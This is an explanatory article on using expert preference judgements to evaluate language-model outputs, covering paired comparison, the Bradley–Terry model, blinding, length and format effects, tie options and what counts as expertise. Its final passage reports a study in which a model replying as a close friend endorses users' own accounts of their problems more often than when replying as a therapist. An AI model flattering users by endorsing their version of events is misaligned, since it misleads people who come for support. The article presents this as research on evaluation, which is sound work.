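# Using expert preference judgements to evaluate language-model outputs

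## What it means to ask experts which output is better

Expert preference evaluation tests a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a request) on work that has no single right answer. Researchers show an expert a task and two finished pieces of work, one from the model and the other usually from a person, and ask which is better. They repeat this over many tasks, often with several experts, and count the choices. Companies and universities have used the method to evaluate answers to science questions, business advice and many kinds of office work.

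In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), an expert compared two answers to a question from the web forum Reddit about why people go bald on top of the head but keep the hair at the sides. One answer came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, a model much weaker than later ones. It gave two causes, that hair follicles on top are more sensitive to the hormone dihydrotestosterone and that the hair at the sides and back gets less sun. The other answer came from a Reddit user, and readers had voted it up. The user said the matter was unsettled and offered one hypothesis, in which the growing skull and muscles stretch a band of tissue over the top of the head and the hormone makes the tension worse. The expert chose the model's answer because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human one "only focuses on one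 theory which might not be 100 percent accurate".

The expert in this example is a coder (papers also say annotator, rater, grader or verifier). A coder's choice of the better of two outputs for the same task is a preference judgement. The Reddit user's answer is the reference output, which researchers compare with the model's output. The task and its two outputs make a pair. Calling an output the reference does not imply that it is good, since its writer may be a forum user, as here, or a senior professional. Xu and colleagues used a forced choice, a design in which the coder must pick one output and may not declare a tie. They also used blinding, which means hiding from coders which output came from the model, by labelling the answers only as A and B.

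The coder's remark about causes is a rationale, the reason a coder gives for a choice. The researchers filed it under "completeness", which is a rationale code, a label from a fixed list. The person or model that assigns the code is the rationale coder, a separate role from the coder who made the choice. This coder also wrote that the decision was difficult. That hints at a near-tie, a pair whose outputs are so close in quality that a competent coder could choose either, although one coder's hesitation is weak evidence for it. The coder also complained that neither answer mentioned heredity, which the coder said causes most baldness. So an expert preferred the model's answer while believing that it left out the main cause, and the preference ranks one output above the other without showing whether either is good.

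### Tasks without an answer key

Expert preference judgements are useful when a program can't check the result as it can for long division, which is the case for much professional work. OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations that call for outputs such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Because such work is hard to grade automatically, *GDPval* uses blinded expert comparison as its main measure. Each comparison took more than an hour of expert time.

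A cheaper alternative to asking experts is to score an output by the words it shares with a reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, which comes from summarization, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. But word overlap may not reflect whether an output is correct. If the reference is "Take the tablet with food", the output "Take the tablet without food" shares four of its five words with the reference but gives the opposite instruction. The output "Swallow each pill during a meal" gives the right instruction but shares no words with the reference.

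Long answers give far more room for this. When Xu and colleagues picked whichever answer had the higher ROUGE score, they matched the experts' choice 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Always picking the longer answer matched it 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations from −0.17 to 0.45 between medical experts' scores and a group of text-similarity measures that included BLEU and ROUGE, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

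Overlap scores remain a poor guide to expert judgement even for better models. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts evaluated six recent models on business questions drawn from real European cases. On the 32 questions used for the overlap test, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 were level on both ROUGE and BLEU, although the experts' average ratings of the three were 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest BLEU score, but the experts had placed it third.

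By contrast, BLEU and ROUGE both correlated at about 0.7 with human grades on 45 solutions in *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law. But the graders used a rubric based on the reference solution, so they were partly grading closeness to the reference. Overlap with a reference seems to predict human grades better the closer the reference is to an answer key.

Scoring by overlap with a reference has a further defect once models write well. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics scored summaries of 48 documents without knowing their source, and typically gave the models' summaries higher marks than the human references. An output can only be better than the reference by differing from it, and differences tend to lower the overlap score. In a preference judgement, the reference is just the other candidate, so experts can choose the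 model's output over it.

### Rating, checking and guessing

People often confuse preference judgements with other tasks given to experts. The most similar is rating, in which an expert scores each output on its own, say from 1 to 5. Suppose a lenient coder gives the model output 5 and the reference 4, and a strict coder gives them 3 and 2. The coders' scores differ by two points on both outputs, but they prefer the same one because each coder is equally strict with both.

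Experts can use the same rating scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert put 10% of their scores at the very ends of the scale, while another put 81% there. Comparing items in pairs brought individual experts' rankings modestly closer to the group's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

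A preference judgement records which output is better but not how good either one is, so a pair that deserves scores of 5 and 4 produces the same judgement as a pair that deserves 2 and 1. To recover some of this information, Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work and asked other experts how bad they were. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert thought the model's work was the better of the two. A loss can therefore mean almost anything from dangerous advice to a usable report with less detail. Some designs collect both scores and preferences from the start. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, coders first score each output from 1 to 5, then optionally label common faults, and finally state a preference.

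A coder can also check an output against a list of requirements, marking each as met or missed without judging which output is better overall. Arnal and colleagues had the same experts rate a set of answers, mark each answer against a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements, and rank the answers by preference. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Within a single coder, tau was 0.77 between the preference ranking and the ranking from ratings, and 0.67 between the preference ranking and the ranking from the checklist. The tasks overlap, but a coder can mark more items as met for one answer and still prefer another. A checklist doesn't cover everything a coder cares about, and it counts a minor requirement the same as a vital one.

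The choice of task also changes how large the gap between people and models looks. Experts' own answers averaged 4.33 on the rating scale, against 4.14 for the best model, Claude Fable 5. On the checklist, they scored 95% and 62%. In the preference rankings, coders put the human answer above every model's 74% of the time. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from 33 questions and the model figures from all 413. The checklist gap is also somewhat suspect because the people who wrote the expert answers also wrote the checklists, and they had to rework each question until a small model met no more than 60% of its checklist.

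Asking readers to guess whether a machine wrote a text is a different task from asking which text is better, although both can involve showing them human and machine texts. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 crowdworkers, none of them recruited for expertise, each read five passages from stories, news articles or recipes. They rated every passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Readers who saw human texts mixed with GPT-2 output identified the author correctly 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3 the figure fell to 49.9%, which is chance. Readers barely agreed with one another, and some took spelling and grammar errors as a sign of a person while others took them as a sign of a machine. One reader thought a machine would not understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3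 had written that passage.

Models have since far surpassed both of these, so the percentages are of historical interest only, but the distinction between guessing who wrote a text and judging which text is better still holds. The researcher can check a guess about authorship against who actually wrote the text, but has no such fact to check a preference judgement against. A coder may recognise the model's output every time and still choose it every time. A text can also sound human without being any good. For example, a fluently written recipe can still produce a bad dinner. Clark and colleagues recommended moving away from humanlikeness and towards whether a text is useful to somebody.

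### Where paired comparison comes from

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a theory of paired comparison for things such as handwriting samples, which people can call better or worse but cannot measure directly. He allowed no "equal" judgements and based the theory on the observation that one person will judge the same pair differently on different occasions. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* that Bradley and Terry had independently rediscovered what the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out for chess in the late 1920s.

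The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive number for its strength. If item A has strength a and item B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A has a strength of 3 and its opponent has a strength of 1, A wins three comparisons in four. Strengths of 30 and 10 give the same result, since only the ratio matters. For a study with one model and one reference, the formula adds nothing to a simple count, because winning 75% of the time is equivalent to being three times as strong.

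The Bradley–Terry model becomes useful when there are more than two items. If A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, then A is six times as strong as C and should beat C in 6 comparisons out of 7, even if nobody has compared the two. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use this method to rank language models from people's votes. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all the items lie on one scale, so no set of strengths will fit preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

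### Three measurements from one set of choices

A study produces a set of choices and, if the coders explained them, a set of rationales. The preference rate is the share of judgements in which coders chose the model output, reported along with how ties were treated. Inter-coder agreement is how often different coders make the same choice on the same pair. Papers often report it as kappa, a family of measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. The distribution of reasons is a count of how often each rationale code was used.

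| Measurement | Question it answers | Xu and colleagues | Patwardhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rate | How often do experts take the model's work over the reference? | 61.8% for GPT-3, averaged over seven fields, no ties allowed | 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, counting ties in its favour |
| Inter-coder agreement | Does the choice depend on who is judging? | About 80% | 71% |
| Distribution of reasons | What do experts say decided it? | Factual accuracy came up most often; ease of understanding was most often decisive | Claude lost most often by failing to follow instructions |

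None of these can substitute for another. If two coders judge the same ten pairs and each chooses the model output five times, the preference rate is 50%. They could still agree on all ten pairs, if they chose it in the same five, or on none, if each chose it only in the five where the other did not.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, retells an example from Bradley and Terry's original work in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. One judge chose the roast from the first diet once in ten comparisons, and the other chose it seven times in ten. A test on the pooled results found no clear difference between the diets because the judges' strong preferences cancelled out.

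Experts' reasons for their preferences can distinguish cases that the other two figures cannot. In *GDPval*, GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mainly because they did not follow the instructions. Two models with the same preference rate could therefore need quite different improvements.

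## Setting up the comparison: references, blinding and permitted answers

A model's win rate depends partly on decisions that researchers make before coders read any outputs. *GDPval* is a useful example because OpenAI published most of the details of its protocol.

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished work, which serves as the reference output. Other people reviewed every task at least three times. The expert comparisons used 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each of the 44 occupations. The team ran each model three times on every one of these tasks, and three experts from the relevant occupation graded each result, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The graders saw the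 request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and justified the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour.

*GDPval* reports average agreement of 71% between two experts who graded the same output. It allowed ties, and scored each judgement 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. If three graders answer "model", "model" and "tie", the three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 67%. Two graders who tossed coins and never declared a tie would average 50%. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from the professional's, so the 71% also depends on which models were in the study.

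### Tasks and references

A preference rate is an average over tasks, so it depends on the mix of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by their total wages in the United States and by whether most of the work happens on a computer. They left out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Among the remaining tasks, models did best on those that take a professional less than two hours, and worse as the tasks got longer. For example, a model that wins 60% of short tasks and 30% of long ones would score 45% on an even mix, and 54% if four tasks in five were short.

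The amount of context in the request also affects the results. Graders considered 89% of the *GDPval* requests well specified, which is probably a higher share than in most offices. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out context such as where to find a figure in the attached files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

In *GDPval*, the person who set each task also produced the reference. That person knew what was wanted, including anything the request left out, which gives the human side a small advantage. Reviewers reduced this advantage by checking that another member of the occupation could do the task from the information given. By the professionals' own estimates, half the tasks took five hours or more, so beating these references means more than beating a forum post, such as the Reddit answer about baldness.

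Reference answers written by professionals can still be too narrow to represent the profession. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice that psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists had written for a column in a Swedish newspaper. The test used six columns, two thirds of them by one author, so the 43 clinicians who judged the pairs were mostly comparing GPT-4 with a single columnist writing for newspaper readers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4 compares with psychologists in general.

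### Length and format

Models often write more than people do, and coders often choose the longer output. This preference is hard to interpret because longer outputs may really be better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Always choosing the longer output would therefore have been far more accurate than the human coders, who chose the better output 66.9% of the time. Among the pairs closest in length, which differed by at most 337 words, coders still chose the better output 64.0% of the time. This suggests they were probably not just rewarding length, although they could still have noticed a difference of up to 337 words.

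Researchers can deal with length before or after the coders see the outputs. Beforehand, they can give the model a target length. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) did this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, a study of who can recognise machine text. For each human article, they had a model write another with the same title and subtitle and a similar number of words. Afterwards, researchers can estimate statistically what the preferences would have been at equal length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French site for comparing models, warns that this can remove a real difference in quality along with the bias, because an answer may be longer when it is more complete. Setting a target length carries the same risk. If a client asked for two pages, matching the lengths is fair. If the model's report is longer because it covers a risk that the professional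 missed, shortening it to match removes a difference that the coder should be judging.

Formatting can also affect preference judgements. In *GDPval*, GPT-5's PDFs often contained stray black squares, and its slides had obvious layout faults. A prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them removed the squares and raised its preference rate by five percentage points. That is a real improvement for a slide deck, where layout is part of the work, but in a study of legal reasoning it would be a nuisance because it wouldn't reflect better reasoning.

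### Hiding the source

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured how authorship labels affect readers' choices. They took 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial episode on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the episode in the same 30 styles. They then recruited 556 general readers online, rather than literary experts, and asked each to choose the passage that better fitted the named style in each of five pairs. They randomly assigned the readers to see no labels, true labels or swapped labels.

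| What readers saw | Chose GPT-4's passage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only "A" and "B" | 55.3% | 52.1–58.5% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 44.6–51.0% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 58.4–64.6% |

The passages were the same in all three groups, so the labels account for the 13.7-point difference between the true-label and swapped-label groups. Labels would also have changed the finding, from a slight preference for GPT-4 in a blind study to no clear preference in a labelled one. Readers who saw labels decided in about 90 seconds, compared with 116 for those who did not, which is consistent with their using the label as a shortcut.

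Some of the effect may be respect for a famous author, because the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin found the same bias when they repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but they used only language models as judges. In the main experiment, labels swayed models more than people, shifting the models' choices by 34.3 points, so hiding the labels is even more important when a model replaces human coders. People seemed harder to sway where they could check the work. One exercise forbids the letter "e", which GPT-4 used nine times. The numbers are small, but crediting GPT-4's version to a human clearly didn't help it. Twelve of 31 readers chose it under its true label, and only six of 33 did under the false one.

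All this is a good reason to remove labels, but coders may still recognise the source. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *GDPval*. They removed model names from the files but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Some people are very good at spotting such signs. Russell and colleagues gave 300 articles, half of them written by models, to five people who often used language models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article. They relied on words typical of models, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, and they still recognised machine text after it was paraphrased. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing did no better than chance, like the crowdworkers in the study by Clark and colleagues. The articles came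 from models of 2024, and text from newer ones may be harder to spot. Still, the coders whom researchers now hire are professionals who work with a language model every day, and they may well recognise its writing.

A coder's guess about who wrote a text can influence their judgement even when the guess is wrong. The clinicians in the Swedish study guessed who had written the advice with 45% accuracy, no better than chance, yet about 94% of the time they preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. Franke Föyen and colleagues read this as a bias towards experts, but the cause could run the other way: a clinician who liked a piece of advice may have concluded that an expert wrote it. Haverals and Martin could show that labels cause a shift because they assigned the labels at random, whereas the clinicians formed their own beliefs.

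If coders' beliefs about the source do influence their choices, the bias in the preference rate depends on how accurate those beliefs are. Suppose two outputs are equally good, and a coder picks the one they believe a human wrote 60% of the time. If the coder guesses the source correctly half the time, the effects cancel and the model wins 50% of comparisons. If the coder guesses correctly 90% of the time, the model wins 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%. As an easy precaution, researchers can ask coders, after they have chosen, which output they think came from the model and how sure they are. They can then check whether the preference rate differs between coders who guessed correctly and those who guessed wrong.

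Researchers can also edit the outputs to make their source harder to recognise. Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points and other signs of machine writing from GPT-4's advice, but this meant that the coders judged an altered version of the model's text. *GDPval* instead accepted the risk that graders would recognise the model's outputs. Editing seems reasonable for studying the content of the advice, but not for studying what a customer would receive.

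### Placement and the number of coders

Some coders favour the output they see first or the one on the left. If the model's output is always on the left and coders pick the left one 60% of the time when they have no preference, the model gets 60% on pairs where it should get 50%. Randomly choosing the side for each pair removes this advantage on average. The habit can still distort agreement between coders, because two coders who always pick the left output agree on every pair if they see the same layout and on none if one of them sees it reversed.

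Researchers who randomise the order of the options can also check whether a judge tends to favour the first or the second. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had an education researcher compare 855 pairs of topic-label sets, which people and language models had assigned to teachers' messages. When the researcher preferred one set, they chose the first in 47.8% of cases and the second in 52.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

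Liu and colleagues used only this coder, so we can't tell from their study whether another expert would have made the same choices. Having several coders judge each pair would help answer that, but a fixed budget would then cover fewer pairs. Six hundred judgements can cover 600 pairs once or 200 pairs three times. Using three coders per pair makes the verdicts more reliable. If each coder independently picks the better output 70% of the time, the majority picks it 78% of the time.

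Studies of this trade-off have reached different conclusions. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, in simulations based on seven datasets, that a fixed budget could give more reproducible results with as many as 100 responses per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how each rater behaves across items raised the best number of responses per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. These results may be compatible, since going from one rating to two may help little where going to dozens helps a lot. But when each judgement takes an hour, hiring 100 experts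 for each pair is impractical. A sensible compromise is to give most pairs to one coder and a random subset to three, which at least measures agreement.

*GDPval* uses nine comparisons per task, with three graders for each of three model outputs. Using several graders shows how much experts differ on the same output, and using several outputs shows how much the model varies between attempts. The professional had only one attempt, so a weak reference affects all nine comparisons. The nine judgements are also evidence about only that task.

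### One verdict or several

*GDPval* had experts rank outputs overall, which leaves each expert to decide what matters. An overall ranking also doesn't show how the expert weighed different qualities. If one output is more accurate and the other better written, two experts who agree on both points may still choose differently.

Rating qualities separately shows where an advantage lies. The Swedish clinicians chose between the two pieces of advice and also rated each from 1 to 5 on scientific quality and three kinds of empathy. GPT-4's advice scored clearly higher on emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05) and on motivational empathy, the drive to respond helpfully to someone's needs (3.66 against 3.27). The gap in scientific quality was smaller (3.46 against 3.21) and could be due to chance. The clinicians favoured GPT-4's advice overall, and without the separate ratings a reader might have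 assumed that it was scientifically better.

In medicine, an overall preference can be misleading. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preference for answers about clinical cases was negatively associated with separate scores for safety-critical qualities. The preferred answers were also systematically longer. Where a mistake could hurt someone, researchers should ask about accuracy separately rather than infer it from an overall preference.

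Separate questions take time, and their terms need defining, since "completeness" may mean different things to a lawyer and a nurse. The answers also can't be combined into an overall verdict unless someone decides how to weigh style against factual errors. Asking for an overall verdict as well, as the Swedish study did, avoids that decision.

### Which answers to allow

Forced choice makes the results easy to analyse because every judgement counts for one side, but it doesn't record whether the coder had a preference. A five-to-five split can come from ten coders who see no difference or from ten who hold strong but opposite views.

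A tie option lets coders report that they see no difference, but it discards any slight preference they had. Coders also differ in how small a difference they will call a tie. *GenArena* (2026) reports that an AI judge comparing images chose the tie option in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. Across all the clear-winner cases, the judge matched people's choice 54.9% of the time with the tie option and 83.9% of the time without it. Tired experts comparing text might also call a tie when one output is clearly better.

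It is also unclear what a tie means. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick a winner or declare a tie. Between 30% and 40% of votes were ties. A tie was 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, as rated by GPT-4.1, and how close the two models were in overall strength hardly mattered. A tie often seems to depend more on the question than on the models, since any competent model can name the capital of France. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties were more common between closely matched models, with a correlation of −0.575 between the share of ties and the size of the preference for one model. Both analyses concern the average strength of models, whereas a near-tie is a property of two particular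 outputs, and two very unequal models can produce one on an easy task.

Liu and colleagues let their coder prefer either set of labels, call both adequate, or call neither adequate. The coder preferred one set in 801 of the 855 pairs, and called both adequate and neither adequate in 27 pairs each. A single tie option would have recorded 54 ties without showing that neither set was adequate in half of them. The design still doesn't record which set the coder leaned towards in those 54 pairs, or whether the preferred set was adequate in the other 801.

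For most studies, a forced choice followed by a question about how strong the preference is would lose the least information. It records which output the expert leans towards and whether the two are nearly tied. Studies need a separate question to find out whether either output is good enough to use.

### Choosing or scoring

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested researchers' common assumption that choosing between two outputs is easier than scoring each one, and so gives cleaner data. They used 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, each with two responses from a language model. The coders were 33 students on a graduate computer science course, with two assigned to each conversation. In one task they scored single responses from 1 to 5 for "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined. In the other they saw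 both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. The same students did both tasks on the same material at different times.

To compare the two formats, the researchers converted each student's scores into a choice of the higher-scoring response, or no preference if the scores were equal. They measured agreement partly with weighted kappa, which treats "A" against "no preference" as a smaller disagreement than "A" against "B".

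| Agreement between two students | From scores | From direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format is clearly better. Direct choices produced more identical answers but also more outright contradictions (19% against 14%). The study of aesthetic judgements described earlier found a modest advantage for comparing, but its coders were experts judging a single quality, whereas the coders here were students with no shared definition of what they were judging.

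The order of the responses does not seem to explain the students' choices. Students preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%, but the first responses had also scored somewhat higher when students saw each response by itself.

More surprisingly, students often disagreed with themselves. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by the same student's scores only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students matched when choosing directly. Students also disagreed about different conversations in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a conversation ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous conversations in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ones. They concluded that difficulty depends more on the format than on the material. That may be too strong, because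 no student did the same task twice, and some might have changed their answers just as often if they had repeated the same format.

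## Who counts as an expert, and how expertise changes the choice

Researchers hire experts rather than students partly because they hope experts will choose more consistently, but "expert" can refer to four things. A credential is a degree, licence or title. Practice is experience of doing the job. Knowledge of the particular question means knowing the facts the task depends on. Training in the judging task means having learned what the researchers want coders to look for and practised looking for it.

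One person may have a credential, daily practice, knowledge of the specific subject or experience as a coder without having the others. Suppose coders must compare two explanations of how a new tax rule affects dairy farms. A retired tax lawyer has the credential but may never have read the rule. A city accountant prepares tax returns every day but has no farmers as clients. A farmer who spent a month working out her own return may know the rule better than either of them. A coder who has already judged 500 tax answers will apply the study's instructions consistently but may miss the same legal error every time.

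Researchers usually recruit experts by credential and practice, which are easy to check but seem to be a poor test of whether someone knows the answer to a given question. *GDPval*, for example, required four years' experience. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with 123 people working in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The participants rated how well they expected one another to do on factual questions about their field, then answered between five and ten of them. They gave higher ratings to more experienced colleagues, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84, but the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop. The groups were small, and in most of them the more highly rated people were slightly more accurate, so there may be a weak link.

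### Trained writers and general readers

Researchers can test whether expertise changes preferences by showing the same pairs to experts and to other people. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this with literary writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work and a description of what should happen in the passage. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's books, leaving out the passage that the writers and models were imitating.

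The same 28 writers then judged the passages, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. Three writers and 19 general readers judged each of the 150 pairs with a prompted model, and three writers and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 pairs with a fine-tuned one. For each pair, they had to choose which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style. For the style question, they also saw the author's original passage. This produced 10,920 blind judgements.

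| Model and question | Readers | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Chose the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | Trained | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 0.58 |
| | General | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted, quality | Trained | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 0.41 |
| | General | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, style | Trained | 8.16 (4.69–14.20) | 74% | 0.54 |
| | General | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% | 0.26 |
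| Fine-tuned, quality | Trained | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 0.67 |
| | General | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds that readers chose the model's passage divided by the odds that they chose the human one, so a ratio above 1 favours the model. For example, trained readers judging style chose the fine-tuned model's passage 200 times out of 270. The odds were 200/70, or 2.86, for the model's passage and 70/200, or 0.35, for the human one, which gives an odds ratio of about 8.16.

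This way of calculating the ratio makes preferences look stronger than they are. Because each choice for one passage is a choice against the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. Readers chose the model 74% of the time, but someone who took 8.16 for the ordinary odds would think the figure was 89%. Similarly, the trained readers chose the human passage about two and a half times as often as the prompted models' passage, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing.

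Even so, the two groups clearly chose differently. When judging quality, trained readers preferred prompted GPT-4o's passages 19% of the time and general readers 62%. Both groups saw the same pairs, so the texts can't explain the gap. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's passages, but general readers still did so by a wider margin. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better with trained readers even without fine-tuning. The difference between the groups would still matter to anyone choosing coders.

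The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. The kappas in the table ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for the trained readers and from 0.08 to 0.26 for the general readers. These are Fleiss' kappas, which can measure agreement among more than two coders. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the low figures, since the researchers required written reasons and screened out people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary more.

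High agreement among experts shows only that they share a standard, which may be wrong. The trained readers came from similar programmes and had written the human passages themselves, so they may have favoured the kind of writing those programmes teach. Agreement among experts also varies by field. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and their kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation but 0.35 for those on the arts.

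Pooling the trained and general readers' judgements would hide their disagreement. Readers preferred the prompted models' writing in 53% of all the judgements of quality, but this figure mostly reflects the general readers, because the trained readers made fewer than one in seven of the judgements.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports interviews with expert writers who learned that they had preferred AI writing. The discovery shook their confidence in their own taste and made them question what good writing is.

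### Knowing the particular question

The creative-writing study compared people with and without literary training. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, held the credential roughly constant and varied how well coders knew the question. They hired five freelancers, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to judge AI-written reports answering research questions in computer science, with no human-written reference. The coders ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed, and the researchers split each ranking into three pairs. The researchers checked how often the coders' preferences matched those of an AI judge, which scored each report on coverage, relevance and citations.

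| How coders got their questions | Questions | Pairs | Overall preference matched the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 600 | 51.6% |
| Chose questions in or near their own field | 20 | 60 | 65.0% |
| Wrote questions on topics they knew intimately | 25 | 75 | 57.3% |

Hwang and colleagues call coders who chose questions near their field "near-experts" and those who judged their own questions "deep experts". Agreement with the AI judge on overall preference was about eight percentage points lower for deep experts than for near-experts. When coders judged each quality separately, deep experts agreed with the AI judge more than near-experts did on relevance (54.7% versus 43.3%), but less on whether citations supported the report's claims (53.3% versus 63.3%). Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations of how far a source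 should support a claim. They conclude that an AI judge can stand in for a near-expert but not yet for a deep expert.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only 60 and 75 pairs, differences of 8 to 11 points could easily arise by chance. The questions and one of the AI systems also changed between the two settings, so depth of knowledge was not the only difference. Two coders judged the same pairs only when the questions were random, so the study can't show whether experts agree with one another more when they know the question better.

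A follow-up gives somewhat better evidence that depth of expertise matters. The researchers revisited 151 cases where a coder and the AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, and showed the coder the judge's verdict, with its reasoning where available. The coder could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own answer about equally often, in 15–17% of cases. Otherwise, near-experts were more likely to switch, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective (p = 0.004). Near-experts seem easier to persuade, though the cases came from only 20 reports and five people.

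Coders who write their own questions also know what they wanted to find out, an advantage that any user has and that is easy to confuse with expertise. When a researcher asks about her own field, she is both an expert and a user, so we can't tell from her choice which role produced it. Hwang and colleagues recommend matching coders to the aim of the evaluation, with deep experts for detailed content and near-experts for predicting what a more general user would think.

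### What users like and what trained coders notice

In emotional support, users and experts may pay attention to different things. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers focused on endorsement, meaning agreement with the user's account of what caused a problem or who was in the wrong. A reply can comfort someone without endorsing their account. According to two AI judges, the friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed the user's account 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did.

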